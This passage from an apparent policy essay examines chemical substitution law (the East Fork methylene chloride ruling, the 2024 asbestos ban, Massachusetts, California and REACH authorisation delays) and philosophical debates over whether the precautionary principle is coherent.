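A court decision on methylene chloride has since cast doubt on how much Congress changed. In 2024 EPA banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict limits. The limit on workers' average exposure over eight hours was 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 25. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*.

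Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, explains the court's reasons. EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, when it should have judged each use separately. The judges found too little evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. They also read "to the extent necessary" as a real limit on EPA's discretion, and thought the agency had moved too close to blanket bans without showing that each use called for one.

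A regulator who may go only as far as necessary still has to explain why a lighter restriction would not be enough, so part of the 1991 test remains even though its wording is gone. The judges did not restore the whole test, because they did not send EPA back to cost out every lighter restriction in turn. Protective equipment plays the same role here as controlled use did in the French case. The WTO panel heard evidence that controls often fail in practice, while the Fifth Circuit thought EPA had assumed without proof that controls were absent.

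The decision also gives Rothschild's argument some support, because much of the decision concerned the quality of EPA's evidence. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found the agency's risk assessment arbitrary and inconsistent with the best available science. EPA may be able to fix some of these problems. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the agency had assessed all 53 uses in 2020 and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them. EPA would still need better evidence about what workers actually wear.

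The same reasoning could apply to the metal workshop. A judge who followed *East Fork* would want to know whether degreasing with trichloroethylene is dangerous in a workshop with good ventilation and masks, and a finding that the solvent is dangerous in general would not answer that question.

### The 2024 asbestos rule

In March 2024, EPA issued a narrower asbestos ban than its 1989 one. It covers only chrysotile asbestos and uses that were still ongoing, such as brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms that some factories use to make chlorine. Firms have from several months to several years to stop, depending on the use. The ban again includes replacement brakes, for which the Fifth Circuit found in 1991 that EPA had not shown the substitutes to be safe.

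Chemical industry associations challenged the ban in court, saying it went too far. The United Steelworkers and health groups also went to court. The union wanted interim protection for more workers who handle asbestos gaskets, and the health groups wanted EPA to ban more uses and fibre types. Gelman (2025) notes in *Asbestos Ban Under Fire* that industry briefs still cited the 1991 ruling on the least burdensome alternative, nine years after Congress had deleted the phrase. EPA considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea in July.

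The case came before the Fifth Circuit. ADAO (2026), a campaign group that took part in the hearing, reports that the government's lawyer said it was unclear when EPA "could ever ban a chemical" if it could not ban asbestos.

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge without answering the question, because none of the challengers had proved standing, the right to sue that comes from having suffered or being about to suffer a real injury. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the industry associations had not shown which companies were their members when they sued, that the union had not named a single exposed worker, and that the judges considered the firefighters' increased risk of disease too speculative.

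The ban therefore remains in force, but no court has decided whether it goes further than necessary. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, mentions in a footnote that the court in *East Fork* struck down a similar rule, but declines to discuss what that means for future cases. If one of the associations had filed a list of its members on time, the court would have had to consider the same arguments against the asbestos ban that were made against the solvent rule.

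Congress may change the test again before a court applies it to asbestos. The Senate has been considering an overhaul of the Act. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged senators in August not to weaken the Act.

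## Who must find the alternatives, and how long it takes

EPA itself had to investigate every lighter restriction on asbestos, and it lost in court partly because it had not done so. Lawmakers can give this kind of work to companies instead. The choice affects the result because companies and regulators know different things and want different answers.

A firm that uses a chemical knows what its process needs, what its customers will accept and what a change would cost. But if it wants to keep the chemical, it gains by reporting that nothing else works. A regulator has no such stake, but it has to learn about each process from outside, often by asking the firms that use it. Companies that sell substitutes also know a good deal, but they gain by reporting that their product works everywhere.

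Lawyers discuss this problem as the burden of proof. *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* (Applegate, 2002) divides the burden into who must produce new information, when, and how persuasive it has to be. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration specifies none of these. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) points out that the Wingspread statement puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity, while the European Commission's 2000 communication lets officials assign the research to anyone, including the regulator.

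A 2017 review for the Government of Canada examined more than 30 policies that promote substitution and found that only a small subset required or encouraged an alternatives assessment. Massachusetts, California and the EU all have policies that do, and all three make companies search for the alternatives.

### Three ways of dividing the work

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires a firm to write a plan every two years if it has at least ten full-time employees and uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The firm must trace how much of the chemical enters each process and where it goes, work out the full cost of using it, and consider ways of using less, such as a different ingredient or a redesigned product. A state-certified planner, often one of the firm's own employees, must approve the plan. The firm keeps the plan and sends the state a summary, but it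 doesn't have to carry out any of the changes.

California's Safer Consumer Products rules took effect in October 2013. When the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control lists a product that contains a worrying chemical, the manufacturer must remove the chemical, stop selling the product in California or analyse the alternatives. The analysis starts with a screening report, followed by a fuller comparison that includes costs. After reading both, the department may do nothing, ask for more information, restrict the product or ban it.

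Under REACH, a company that wants to keep using a listed chemical after its ban date must apply for authorisation and prove that it meets the legal conditions. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), one on risk and one on economics, give their opinions. The Commission then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it.

| | Massachusetts | California | EU (REACH) |
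|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | The firm using the chemical | The maker of a listed product | The company applying |
| When | Every two years | First report within 180 days of listing | Usually 18 months before the ban date |
| Whom it must persuade | Nobody | The state, which may restrict the product | The Commission and the member states |
| Meanwhile | Use continues | Sales continue | Use continues if the company applied on time |

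### What planning achieved

Massachusetts has reported that between 1990 and 2005, after adjustment for changes in production, the firms covered by the act cut their use of toxic chemicals by roughly 40%, their toxic waste by about 70% and their releases to the local environment by about 90%.

These figures cannot show that planning caused the improvement. Releases fell across the United States in the same period, as the federal government tightened other rules and made companies publish what they released. Some manufacturing also moved abroad. A plant can also drop out of the figures by falling just below the reporting threshold. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such dropouts might explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

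To separate the effect of planning from everything else, a researcher needs similar plants that did not have to plan. Bennear had found some for an earlier study, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen states had adopted planning laws of this general kind and the others had not, so Bennear could follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in both groups of states and calculate

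effect = (change at plants with a planning law) − (change at plants without one).

For example, if releases fell by 50% in the planning states and by 30% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the laws under this method would be 20 percentage points, rather than the 50 that a report on the planning states alone would suggest.

Bennear estimated that the state planning laws cut releases by nearly 30%. Plants that had to plan were also more likely to report changes that prevent pollution at its source. Bennear could detect the effect on releases for only about six years after a state adopted its law. Firms may have run out of cheap improvements.

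States that passed planning laws may already have been more worried about pollution, and their plants might have improved faster without the laws. Bennear also measured releases in pounds, so a plant that replaced a chemical with a smaller amount of a more harmful one would appear to have improved. Still, Bennear's comparison is much better evidence than the state's own totals, and it suggests that a duty to look for alternatives can change what firms do even when they are free to ignore what they find. That fits what Ashford and Zwetsloot found in their Dutch and Greek pilots.

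Planning also causes little delay, because the firm doesn't need anyone's permission to act. But a firm whose safer option costs more can write the plan and carry on as before.

### California's slow start

California asks for much more and has moved more slowly. The department took almost four years to list its first product, children's foam sleeping mats containing either of two flame retardants. In October 2017 the review for the Government of Canada predicted that the state would require a more comprehensive assessment than any earlier policy had, but reported that no company had yet done one. Ten years after the rules took effect, the list still had fewer than ten products.

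Most of this delay came before any company had to compare alternatives. The department must justify each listing through a formal rulemaking, so it carries the burden of proof until the listing is final, when the burden passes to the manufacturer.

In 2020 researchers reported that 6PPD, a chemical that protects the rubber in car tyres, reacts with ozone to form a substance that kills coho salmon. California listed tyres containing 6PPD in October 2023, and a group of manufacturers filed a joint screening report in March 2024. They said they had found no ready replacement and proposed several chemicals for further study. They may be right, although companies that wanted to keep 6PPD would be expected to say the same. The chemical stops tyres from cracking, and a tyre that fails at speed can kill people.

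### Who applies under REACH, and who succeeds

The REACH record is much larger. Doyle (2025), who heads a risk management unit at ECHA, reports in *Authorisation and Restrictions* that companies had applied to start or extend authorisations for 585 uses, 55% of which involved chromium(VI), a family of cancer-causing compounds that includes chromium trioxide. That was far more than officials had predicted when they listed the compounds.

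Most applicants seem to succeed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, opened an inquiry into delays. The resulting *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, published in June 2025, reports the Commission's statement that the expert committees' opinions were positive in almost all the applications processed by early 2025. To show that it was willing to refuse applications, the Commission listed seven cases in which it had proposed refusal, two of which ended when the companies withdrew.

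A high success rate could mean that the committees are easy to convince, or that only companies with a real need apply, since a company with a good substitute has little reason to pay for an application. Doyle reports that 27 of the 59 substances on the list had attracted no applications, which gives some support to the second explanation.

That is probably the most encouraging number in the REACH record, but it has the same weakness as the Massachusetts totals. Some users will have switched because of the ban, but others may have moved production outside the EU or given up the chemical years earlier for other reasons. The number also doesn't show what users switched to, so it doesn't rule out regrettable substitution.

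Some authorised uses do not seem pressing. In February 2026 the Commission partly granted a Romanian company's application to use chromium trioxide to etch plastic before plating it. According to EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, the purpose was a durable decorative finish for coffee machines and bathroom fittings. This use would be hard to justify under the Commission's essential-use test, but REACH doesn't apply that test.

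### Where the time goes

Once the committees have given their opinions, the law allows the Commission three months to draft a decision. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average and several years in some cases. Discussions among the member states then added months or years. The Ombudsman called the failure to meet the deadline maladministration and a serious risk to public health.

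Those 14.5 months begin only after the experts have finished comparing the alternatives, so the comparison can't be the main cause of this part of the delay. Doyle, an ECHA official, says that ECHA's committees deliver their opinions within the legal time limits. That account may be slightly too favourable. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) praises the committees for issuing more opinions than expected but also mentions backlogs, and ECHA's five-year report, summarised by Certifico (2026), lists their workload as a limitation of the system.

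The Commission blamed the delay on an unexpectedly large number of applications, disagreements between member states, and recent court judgments on the burden of proof that made it reassess every pending application. The European Ombudsman accepted that these factors might have contributed to the delay, but not that they justified it. The Commission's own guidelines say that the two departments that draft decisions should in principle follow the committees' opinions, so she found it hard to see how the departments could disagree for months or years. She also thought that the Commission lengthened the process by seeking member states' views before it finished a draft.

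The Commission's point about the number of applications is convincing, since chromium alone accounted for more than 300 uses, but the volume doesn't explain why weak applications stayed in the queue. The European Ombudsman's staff inspected 12 applications and found that serious doubts about whether companies had proved their case dragged on instead of being settled at the start. The Commission was reluctant to reject applications that the committees had supported, because it expected the companies to sue. Putting the burden of proof on applicants saves time only if officials are willing to refuse those who don't meet it.

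### What a delay is worth

A company may profit from a slow decision, because it can keep using its chemical in the meantime. Let s be the amount it saves each year by not switching, w the wait in years and c the cost of applying. Even a company that is certain to be refused gains by applying if

s × w > c.

Suppose the metal workshop with greasy parts were in the EU and spent $30,000 on a hopeless application to keep using trichloroethylene, because water-based cleaning would cost it an extra $40,000 a year. Counting only the time the Commission takes to draft its decision, the workshop would save $10,000 if the Commission met its three-month deadline and about $48,000 if it took the average 14.5 months. The application would therefore make money only if the Commission missed its deadline by long enough, as it does on average. The workers would then also breathe trichloroethylene for almost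 a year longer.

The European Ombudsman wrote that she could not rule out that some applicants exploit the system by submitting incomplete applications, though she did not identify any who had. But delay also hurts honest companies, which must plan investments without knowing whether they will be allowed to keep their process.

### Does comparing options make delay worse?

Critics can say that a duty to compare gives opponents of a restriction more points at which to delay it. Somebody has to define the function, list the options, deal with missing data and decide what is affordable, and a company that benefits from the old chemical can dispute every answer. In the lead chromates case, for example, DCC Maastricht applied for authorisation in 2013, the dispute about alternatives ended in court in 2021, and the Commission moved to refuse the authorisation only after that.

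Other procedures are slow too, which weakens this criticism. EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban, mostly on risks and costs. The EU's attempt to restrict chromium(VI) directly, without individual applications, began in September 2023, when the Commission asked ECHA for a proposal. ECHA submitted one in April 2025, and its committees support it, according to *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (Szombathy, December 2026). The Commission still has to decide, and ECHA has proposed an 18-month transition after that.

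The claim that comparison avoids endless analysis is only partly true. Once officials know that one option is safer than another, they can stop analyzing without settling exactly how dangerous either one is. But they can still put off the decision.

### Deadlines, screening and interim limits

Deadlines are the most obvious remedy, but they achieve little when officials face no consequences for missing them, as REACH has shown. A phase-out date that takes effect unless someone shows that there is no alternative should work better, because any delay then hurts the company that wants to continue. The ban dates in REACH are supposed to work this way, but companies can continue while their applications are pending, which removes most of the pressure on them.

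Abolishing that right would be harsh, because a factory with a strong case might have to close just because the Commission was slow. A milder reform would reserve the right for companies whose applications pass a proper check at the start. According to the European Ombudsman, the committees' initial check covers only whether "all the boxes have been ticked". She suggested that they flag inadequate applications early, so that the Commission could dismiss them and the companies would have to stop using the chemical. The Commission did not accept her recommendation to dismiss such applications promptly.

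A short screening can also save work later. California's two-stage analysis is designed to do this. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* found that two of the 20 methods it reviewed offer several levels of detail, so a small firm can begin with a simple version. Screening is safer for rejecting options than for approving them. A quick screening of n-propyl bromide in the 1990s would have found little evidence against it, because hardly anyone had studied it.

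Since 2022, a California law has also let the department rely on published studies of alternatives and go straight to a restriction, instead of making each manufacturer produce its own study. This returns part of the search to the regulator. It makes sense where someone has already studied the alternatives, but it won't help with a product like tyres if the published research contains no good substitute.

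Interim restrictions would reduce the harm done during a delay without shortening it. Under REACH, the conditions in an authorisation, such as monitoring, apply only once the Commission has granted it, so a slow decision can let a company operate longer without them. Regulators could impose basic exposure limits from the day a company applies, much as EPA's trichloroethylene rule protects workers while firms switch to alternatives.

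Regulators risk restricting something harmless. Garnett and Parsons cite a study of 88 cases of precaution that critics called false alarms. The study concluded that only four were false alarms, and that the rest were either real risks or cases where "the jury is still out". Some of the unresolved cases may yet turn out to be false alarms, so there were at least four. Applegate argues that action taken under uncertainty has to be tentative, with somebody responsible for finding out more. An interim restriction therefore needs a review date and someone who has to supply the evidence by then.

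### From authorisation to restriction

The Commission has concluded that authorisation is too burdensome for widely used chemicals and is turning to restrictions, which apply to everyone and require no individual applications. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages.

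The chromium(VI) proposal would ban the compounds except in six categories of use, where companies would have to keep workers' exposure and emissions below fixed limits. Doyle explains that in April 2024, after seeing ECHA's initial findings, the Commission told the agency to add barium chromate. That compound does not currently need authorisation, so it could become a regrettable substitute.

This approach avoids hundreds of applications, but it makes the regulator responsible again for finding alternatives. ECHA had to ask companies twice for information on exposure, costs and alternatives, and heard from only about 30% of those using chromium(VI) in the EU. The six categories are also broad, including electroplating on metal, electroplating on plastic and "other surface treatments", so a company in one of them could keep using chromium(VI) without showing that it had looked for anything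 better. Workers may be safer, because the limits would apply to all of them. But in those categories regulators would start by deciding how much exposure is acceptable, which O'Brien wanted them to stop doing.

The European Ombudsman thinks the Commission should not avoid adding chemicals to the authorisation list merely because restrictions are easier to administer. Companies that already have authorisations are in no hurry to find alternatives. CDX, a regulatory news service, reports that the Commission extended many chromium authorisations to July 2030.

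### Substitution plans and the shelved reform

Only some applicants under REACH currently have to submit a substitution plan, or timetable for switching. EEB and ChemSec want every company that uses one of the most harmful chemicals to have a plan for each use, review it at least once a year and actively search for alternatives. A company that failed to produce a plan would lose the right to apply for authorisation and would have to pay a yearly fee that rose over time.

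The two groups still oppose letting a plan justify continued use. They argue that firm phase-out dates have been the main incentive to substitute, and that officials cannot easily judge or monitor a company's promises. They also want ECHA to run a public platform where sellers could describe their alternatives. Officials could then weigh the applicant's evidence that it can't switch against evidence from sellers, who have an interest in showing that it can.

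Industry complains mainly about paperwork. The German chemical industry association VCI, quoted in C&I's *EU REACH regulation*, says that companies need less bureaucracy and more trust in innovation. Yearly plans for every use would add bureaucracy. A manufacturer could also fairly object that nobody can promise when research will succeed, and that a detailed plan might reveal to competitors what it is working on. These are good reasons to keep parts of a plan confidential and let the dates change, but weaker reasons to have no plan, since Bennear found an effect from plans that nobody enforced.

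Making plans compulsory for everyone would probably have required the REACH reform that the Commission promised in 2020. The Commission produced a first version in September 2025, but the National Law Review reports that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected it the same month. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not go ahead with the reform, because companies needed legal certainty.

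Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). Campaigners had complained about lobbying. One group, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, and 14 with civil society.

The Commission still plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which it can do without the Parliament's usual involvement. It does not appear to be considering changes to the authorisation procedure. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported in August that nobody expected major changes to REACH soon. The three-month deadline therefore remains in the law, as does the right to keep using a chemical while the Commission's decision is overdue.

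## Whether comparison answers the charge that precaution forbids everything

If a precautionary principle forbids every option, nobody can obey it. This incoherence objection is separate from the problem that slow officials can paralyse a decision, because it would apply even if they met every deadline.

### Sunstein's argument

The best-known version of the objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Sunstein had no quarrel with weak versions of the principle such as Principle 15, which he thought sensible, if close to a truism. He was attacking a strong version, under which a merely possible threat to people or the environment is enough to require regulation, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. (The risk does have to be scientifically plausible.)

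The argument has two premises:

- every option, including regulation and doing nothing, carries some plausible risk;
- the strong principle forbids any option that carries a plausible risk.

The strong principle therefore forbids every option, so Sunstein objects that it "leads in no direction at all", rather than that it leads to too much regulation.

Most of his examples support the first premise. In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. The head of the EPA feared that the expense would close some local water systems and lead people to dig wells containing even more arsenic. A country that bans nuclear power may likewise burn more coal. Regulation can also take away something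 useful. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die before effective treatments are approved.

Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they look at one risk at a time. Dangers that come easily to mind get most of the attention, and a possible loss feels worse than an equal missed gain. Someone thinking about reactor accidents will conclude that precaution rules out nuclear power, and may never ask what it implies about coal.

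### The premise that comparison drops

Although every option carries risk, the least-harmful rule doesn't forbid them all, because a risk disqualifies an option only if another feasible option does less harm. In the metal workshop with greasy parts, all four options might do some harm, including the process that needs no degreasing. The strong principle would forbid all four. The least-harmful rule permits water-based cleaning or, if the owner can afford it, the process that needs no degreasing.

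A rule of this kind permits at least one option if the list is finite and the ranking has no cycles. If you start with any option and keep moving to a less harmful one, you never return to an option you have left, because there are no cycles. Since the list is finite, you must eventually reach an option with no less harmful alternative, and the rule permits that option.

Real lists are finite, but cycles are less exotic than they sound. Suppose an assessor ranks three cleaning methods on three counts, with 1 as the least harmful, and prefers whichever method does better on most counts:

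| Method | Workers | River | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Y does less harm than X to the river and the neighbours. Z does less harm than Y to the workers and the neighbours. But X does less harm than Z to the workers and the river, so every method has a rival that beats it on two of the three harms, and the assessor has to reject all three. Giving each method a single harm score avoids this problem, because at least one method will then have no rival with a lower score.

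Sunstein quotes the Wingspread statement as an example of a stronger precautionary principle, but he stops before the sentence about alternatives. In a footnote, he does grant that it may be sensible to replace both coal and nuclear power with something like solar power, but he objects that such alternatives have problems of feasibility and expense. That was a fair point in 2003, but it only reduces the number of options to compare. If coal and nuclear power were the only feasible options, the least-harmful rule would still permit at least one of them.

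Defenders of precaution have tried other replies, and the philosopher of science Daniel Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* why several of them fail. One is to apply the principle only when evidence of harm reaches a minimum, but the evidence that a precaution has harmful side effects may reach that minimum too. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is aimed at, so that giving antibiotics before surgery counts as a precaution against infection even if it helps resistant bacteria spread. Steel sees no good reason to ignore the resistant bacteria, and thinks this reply confirms Sunstein's suspicion that people fixate on one threat. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But regulating is itself an action, so the weightier duty would count against any regulation that does harm.

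### Options that are bad in different ways

Suppose that one solvent harms workers and another harms fish, and nobody can say which is worse. If the least-harmful rule forbids an option only when another is less harmful, it permits both solvents, because neither is less harmful than the other. The rule then escapes Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything. A similarly worded rule that required proof that an option was the least harmful would still face the objection, because nobody could prove this of either solvent and the rule would forbid both.

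Permitting both solvents gives little guidance. Defenders reply that the lack of a single answer reflects people's values, and that a method which produced one would hide that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites authors who think it irrational to treat money, lives and species as if they shared a common scale when they don't. Somebody then has to choose between the solvents openly, as Ashford and Winter recommend.

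Such gaps may also be narrower than they look. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson argues in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) that two goods can lack a common measure and still be comparable when the amounts are very different. People may be unable to rank a fairly free life against a fairly pleasant one, yet agree that a very pleasant life with a little freedom is at least as good as one with slightly more freedom and hardly any pleasure. Similarly, an assessor who can't weigh ten sick workers against a damaged stream could still judge a dead river to be worse than one mild headache.

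### When every option could end in catastrophe

Some precautionary rules eliminate dangerous options. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated one in 2003 that removes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. If every option has such a probability, the rule forbids them all, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

A comparative rule can avoid forbidding every option by preferring the one that makes catastrophe least likely. This is a slight problem for defenders of precaution, because the rule requires comparing likelihoods, and the principle is supposed to help when scientists can't say how likely a harm is.

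Stefánsson answers that people can often rank likelihoods without putting numbers on them. He imagines an official considering solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. The official has good evidence that this would make a climate catastrophe less likely, but suspects that such a novel measure could cause an unforeseen disaster. Even without figures, the official might reasonably judge that the reduction in the first danger outweighs the increase in the second. Stefánsson would give such a judgement less weight than a measured frequency, but thinks ignoring it altogether would be unreasonable.

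Comparison works only for harms that somebody has at least considered. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) discusses cases where nobody knew the full set of possible outcomes, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Anyone who compared refrigerants before scientists suspected the damage would have had good reasons to choose chlorofluorocarbons, which are neither very toxic nor flammable. Comparison would not have left that person paralysed, but it would have led to the wrong choice.

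### Lost benefits and cost-benefit analysis

The example of slow drug testing raises a different difficulty. If an assessor counts only the harm that a new drug might do, longer testing will always look better. Counting the patients who die waiting as a harm of the delay is fairer, but it is hard to know where to stop, because money spent on any precaution could have saved lives elsewhere. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) responds to a proposal to count such missed opportunities as harms, and warns that this has a "potentially devastating implication". If they are counted this way, every precaution that costs money does some harm.

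An assessor who adds up all the good and bad effects is also doing something very like cost-benefit analysis. That would suit Sunstein, who recommends balancing costs against benefits in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005). Some critics go further and say that any coherent precautionary principle is redundant, because ordinary methods of managing risk already allow for caution. Defenders answer that those methods allow precaution but don't require it.

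The least-harmful rule counts some lost benefits but not all. Every option must provide the required function, and an assessor can include deaths from untreated disease without including every dollar. Cost matters only in deciding which options are feasible. Cost-benefit analysis instead values each effect at what people would pay for it, multiplies that value by the effect's probability and adds up the results. Steel argues that officials can't do this without numerical probabilities, so a principle against using uncertainty as an excuse requires them to use another method. Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, objects that adding up costs and benefits ignores who receives them and whether people agreed to take the risk.

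These differences in method may not change the answer. In the workshop, a $50,000 cost cap and weighted scoring can both lead to water-based cleaning.

Sunstein and the defenders also disagree about whether health should take priority over cost. He found much of the European Commission's 2000 communication on precaution sensible, but he objected to its claim that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. He wrote that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage health. Anyone who accepts a cost cap concedes that some improvements in health cost too much, so the remaining dispute is whether cost should matter below the cap. Sunstein would want a firm to ask whether the last $40,000 was worth spending, while the least-harmful rule requires the firm to spend it if doing so reduces harm at all.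 Sunstein's position is stronger when the reduction is trivial. But his method requires putting a price on illness, and the people who fall ill may not accept a price someone else chose.

### Steel's version

Steel's own answer to Sunstein does not rely on ranking harms. He treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how serious the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. Each way of filling the blanks gives a version of the principle. One of his examples includes a search for alternatives, since it requires people to replace an activity with something else, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm.

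Steel then sets two conditions, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle can justify a precaution only if that version doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the least costly precaution that meets the first condition. This closely resembles the least-burdensome rule, but Steel adds that officials mustn't delay endlessly because they are uncertain which precaution is least costly.

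Steel's main example is climate change. Boyer-Kassem's *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2019) quotes the version of the principle that Steel favours, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions meet this condition because there is a plausible mechanism by which they could severely harm many millions of people. So officials should restrict emissions, perhaps with a carbon tax.

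Consistency requires putting the tax through the same test. Steel cites estimates that an effective tax would reduce the world's output by between 1% and 3.5% by 2050, and he sees little basis for calling this an economic catastrophe. If the world economy would otherwise have doubled by then, it would still grow by 93% on the higher estimate. The tax therefore passes. An order to stop burning all fossil fuels next week would presumably fail, because there is a plausible mechanism by which it could cause famine.

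The answer also depends on how much evidence the version of the precautionary principle demands. If a mere possibility of catastrophe were enough, the tax would fail as well, since anyone can imagine it leading to a depression and then a war. Steel advises choosing a safety target first, then demanding the least evidence that still gives a consistent recommendation. Precaution can't justify a measure that no version can consistently recommend. Steel mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example.

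### What counts as a catastrophe

Another philosopher, Neil Manson, reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and objected that it never defines "catastrophe". Steel gives one case that most people would call catastrophic and another that most people wouldn't, but he doesn't explain how to judge the cases in between. Manson asks what makes something a health or economic catastrophe, and how to compare the two. The word "irreversible" is also unclear, because Steel seems to use it for damage that takes a long time to repair but doesn't say how long.

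In the climate example, someone who thinks that losing 3.5% of the world's output would be a catastrophe can use Steel's own version to reject the carbon tax, and the two conditions give no grounds for calling that person wrong.

Steel could reply that the decision-maker defines the harm by choosing the safety target, but this doesn't show that the definition is a good one. The philosopher Christian Munthe makes a similar point in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015). Consistency tests particular precautions rather than versions of the principle. A version that banned everything would be useless, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns, but the test would not show that it was mistaken. Many other versions do recommend precautions consistently, at very different costs, and Munthe thinks that choosing between them requires an ethical theory of risk. The least-burdensome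 rule has a similar gap, because it doesn't set the level of protection.

Ranking options avoids part of Manson's objection. An official can judge that a carbon tax would do less harm than unchecked warming without deciding whether either is a catastrophe. But the official still has to compare lost income with lost lives, so Manson's question about comparing different kinds of harm applies to alternatives assessment too.

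### Peterson's proof

In 2006 Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent. His charge differs from Sunstein's. He argued that precaution conflicts with other conditions that a rational decision-maker should accept, whereas Sunstein argued that it forbids everything. Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution. As Boyer-Kassem explains it, the most general form of the proof has four conditions:

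- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the option that makes this less likely, as long as the chances aren't negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
- **Trade-offs.** Some non-negligible change in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly balance a change in the chances of better and worse ordinary outcomes. (Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.)
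- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
- **Order.** Preferences cover all the options and never run in a circle.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. He found the three besides precaution reasonable, so he rejected precaution, at least as a rule for choosing between actions. He thought it could still guide what officials believe.

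Comparing options does not avoid the objection that precaution forbids everything, because Peterson's precaution condition already compares them. Stefánsson later strengthened Peterson's proof by dropping one of its conditions and requiring only that a benefit could at least make up for some increase in catastrophic risk, not balance it exactly.

An invented example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a planner cares about catastrophic risk but ignores differences of less than one percentage point, and is considering four policies:

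| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | Small |
| 2 | 2.4% | Moderate |
| 3 | 2.8% | Large |
| 4 | 3.2% | Very large |

Each policy is only 0.4 points riskier than the one above it, and its extra benefit makes up for that. So the planner prefers policy 2 to policy 1, policy 3 to policy 2, and policy 4 to policy 3. But policy 4 is 1.2 points riskier than policy 1, a difference too large to ignore, so the planner also prefers policy 1 to policy 4. These preferences form a cycle: whichever policy the planner picks, they prefer another. A comparative rule must avoid such cycles to answer Sunstein.

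The planner could instead ignore any catastrophic risk that falls below a fixed level, such as 1%. Stefánsson shows that this avoids the circle but means the planner can no longer judge policies or products one at a time. If ten products each carry an independent 0.3% risk of catastrophe, each is well below the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 3%. The planner would have to assess everything at once, which Stefánsson says isn't feasible. This should worry alternatives assessors, who usually look at one product or use at a time.

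### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but rejects its premises. One objection is that the proof covers only cases where someone could, at least in principle, list the possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when that is impossible.

He also thinks Peterson has misdescribed precaution, because Peterson's condition covers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try either of two methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first method kills the team in eight scenarios, each with a 3% probability, while the second kills it in one scenario with a 10% probability. Under Peterson's condition, the first method is preferable because 3% is lower than 10%, even though its total risk is 24%.

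Stefánsson replies that decision theorists would merge the eight scenarios because they all have the same result. He adds that the condition works where each option has only one possible fatal outcome. If precaution leads to problems even in these simple cases, he argues, any general principle that includes them has problems too. His reply seems right about the leak as described, but Boyer-Kassem's example still shows that nobody should use Peterson's condition as a complete rule.

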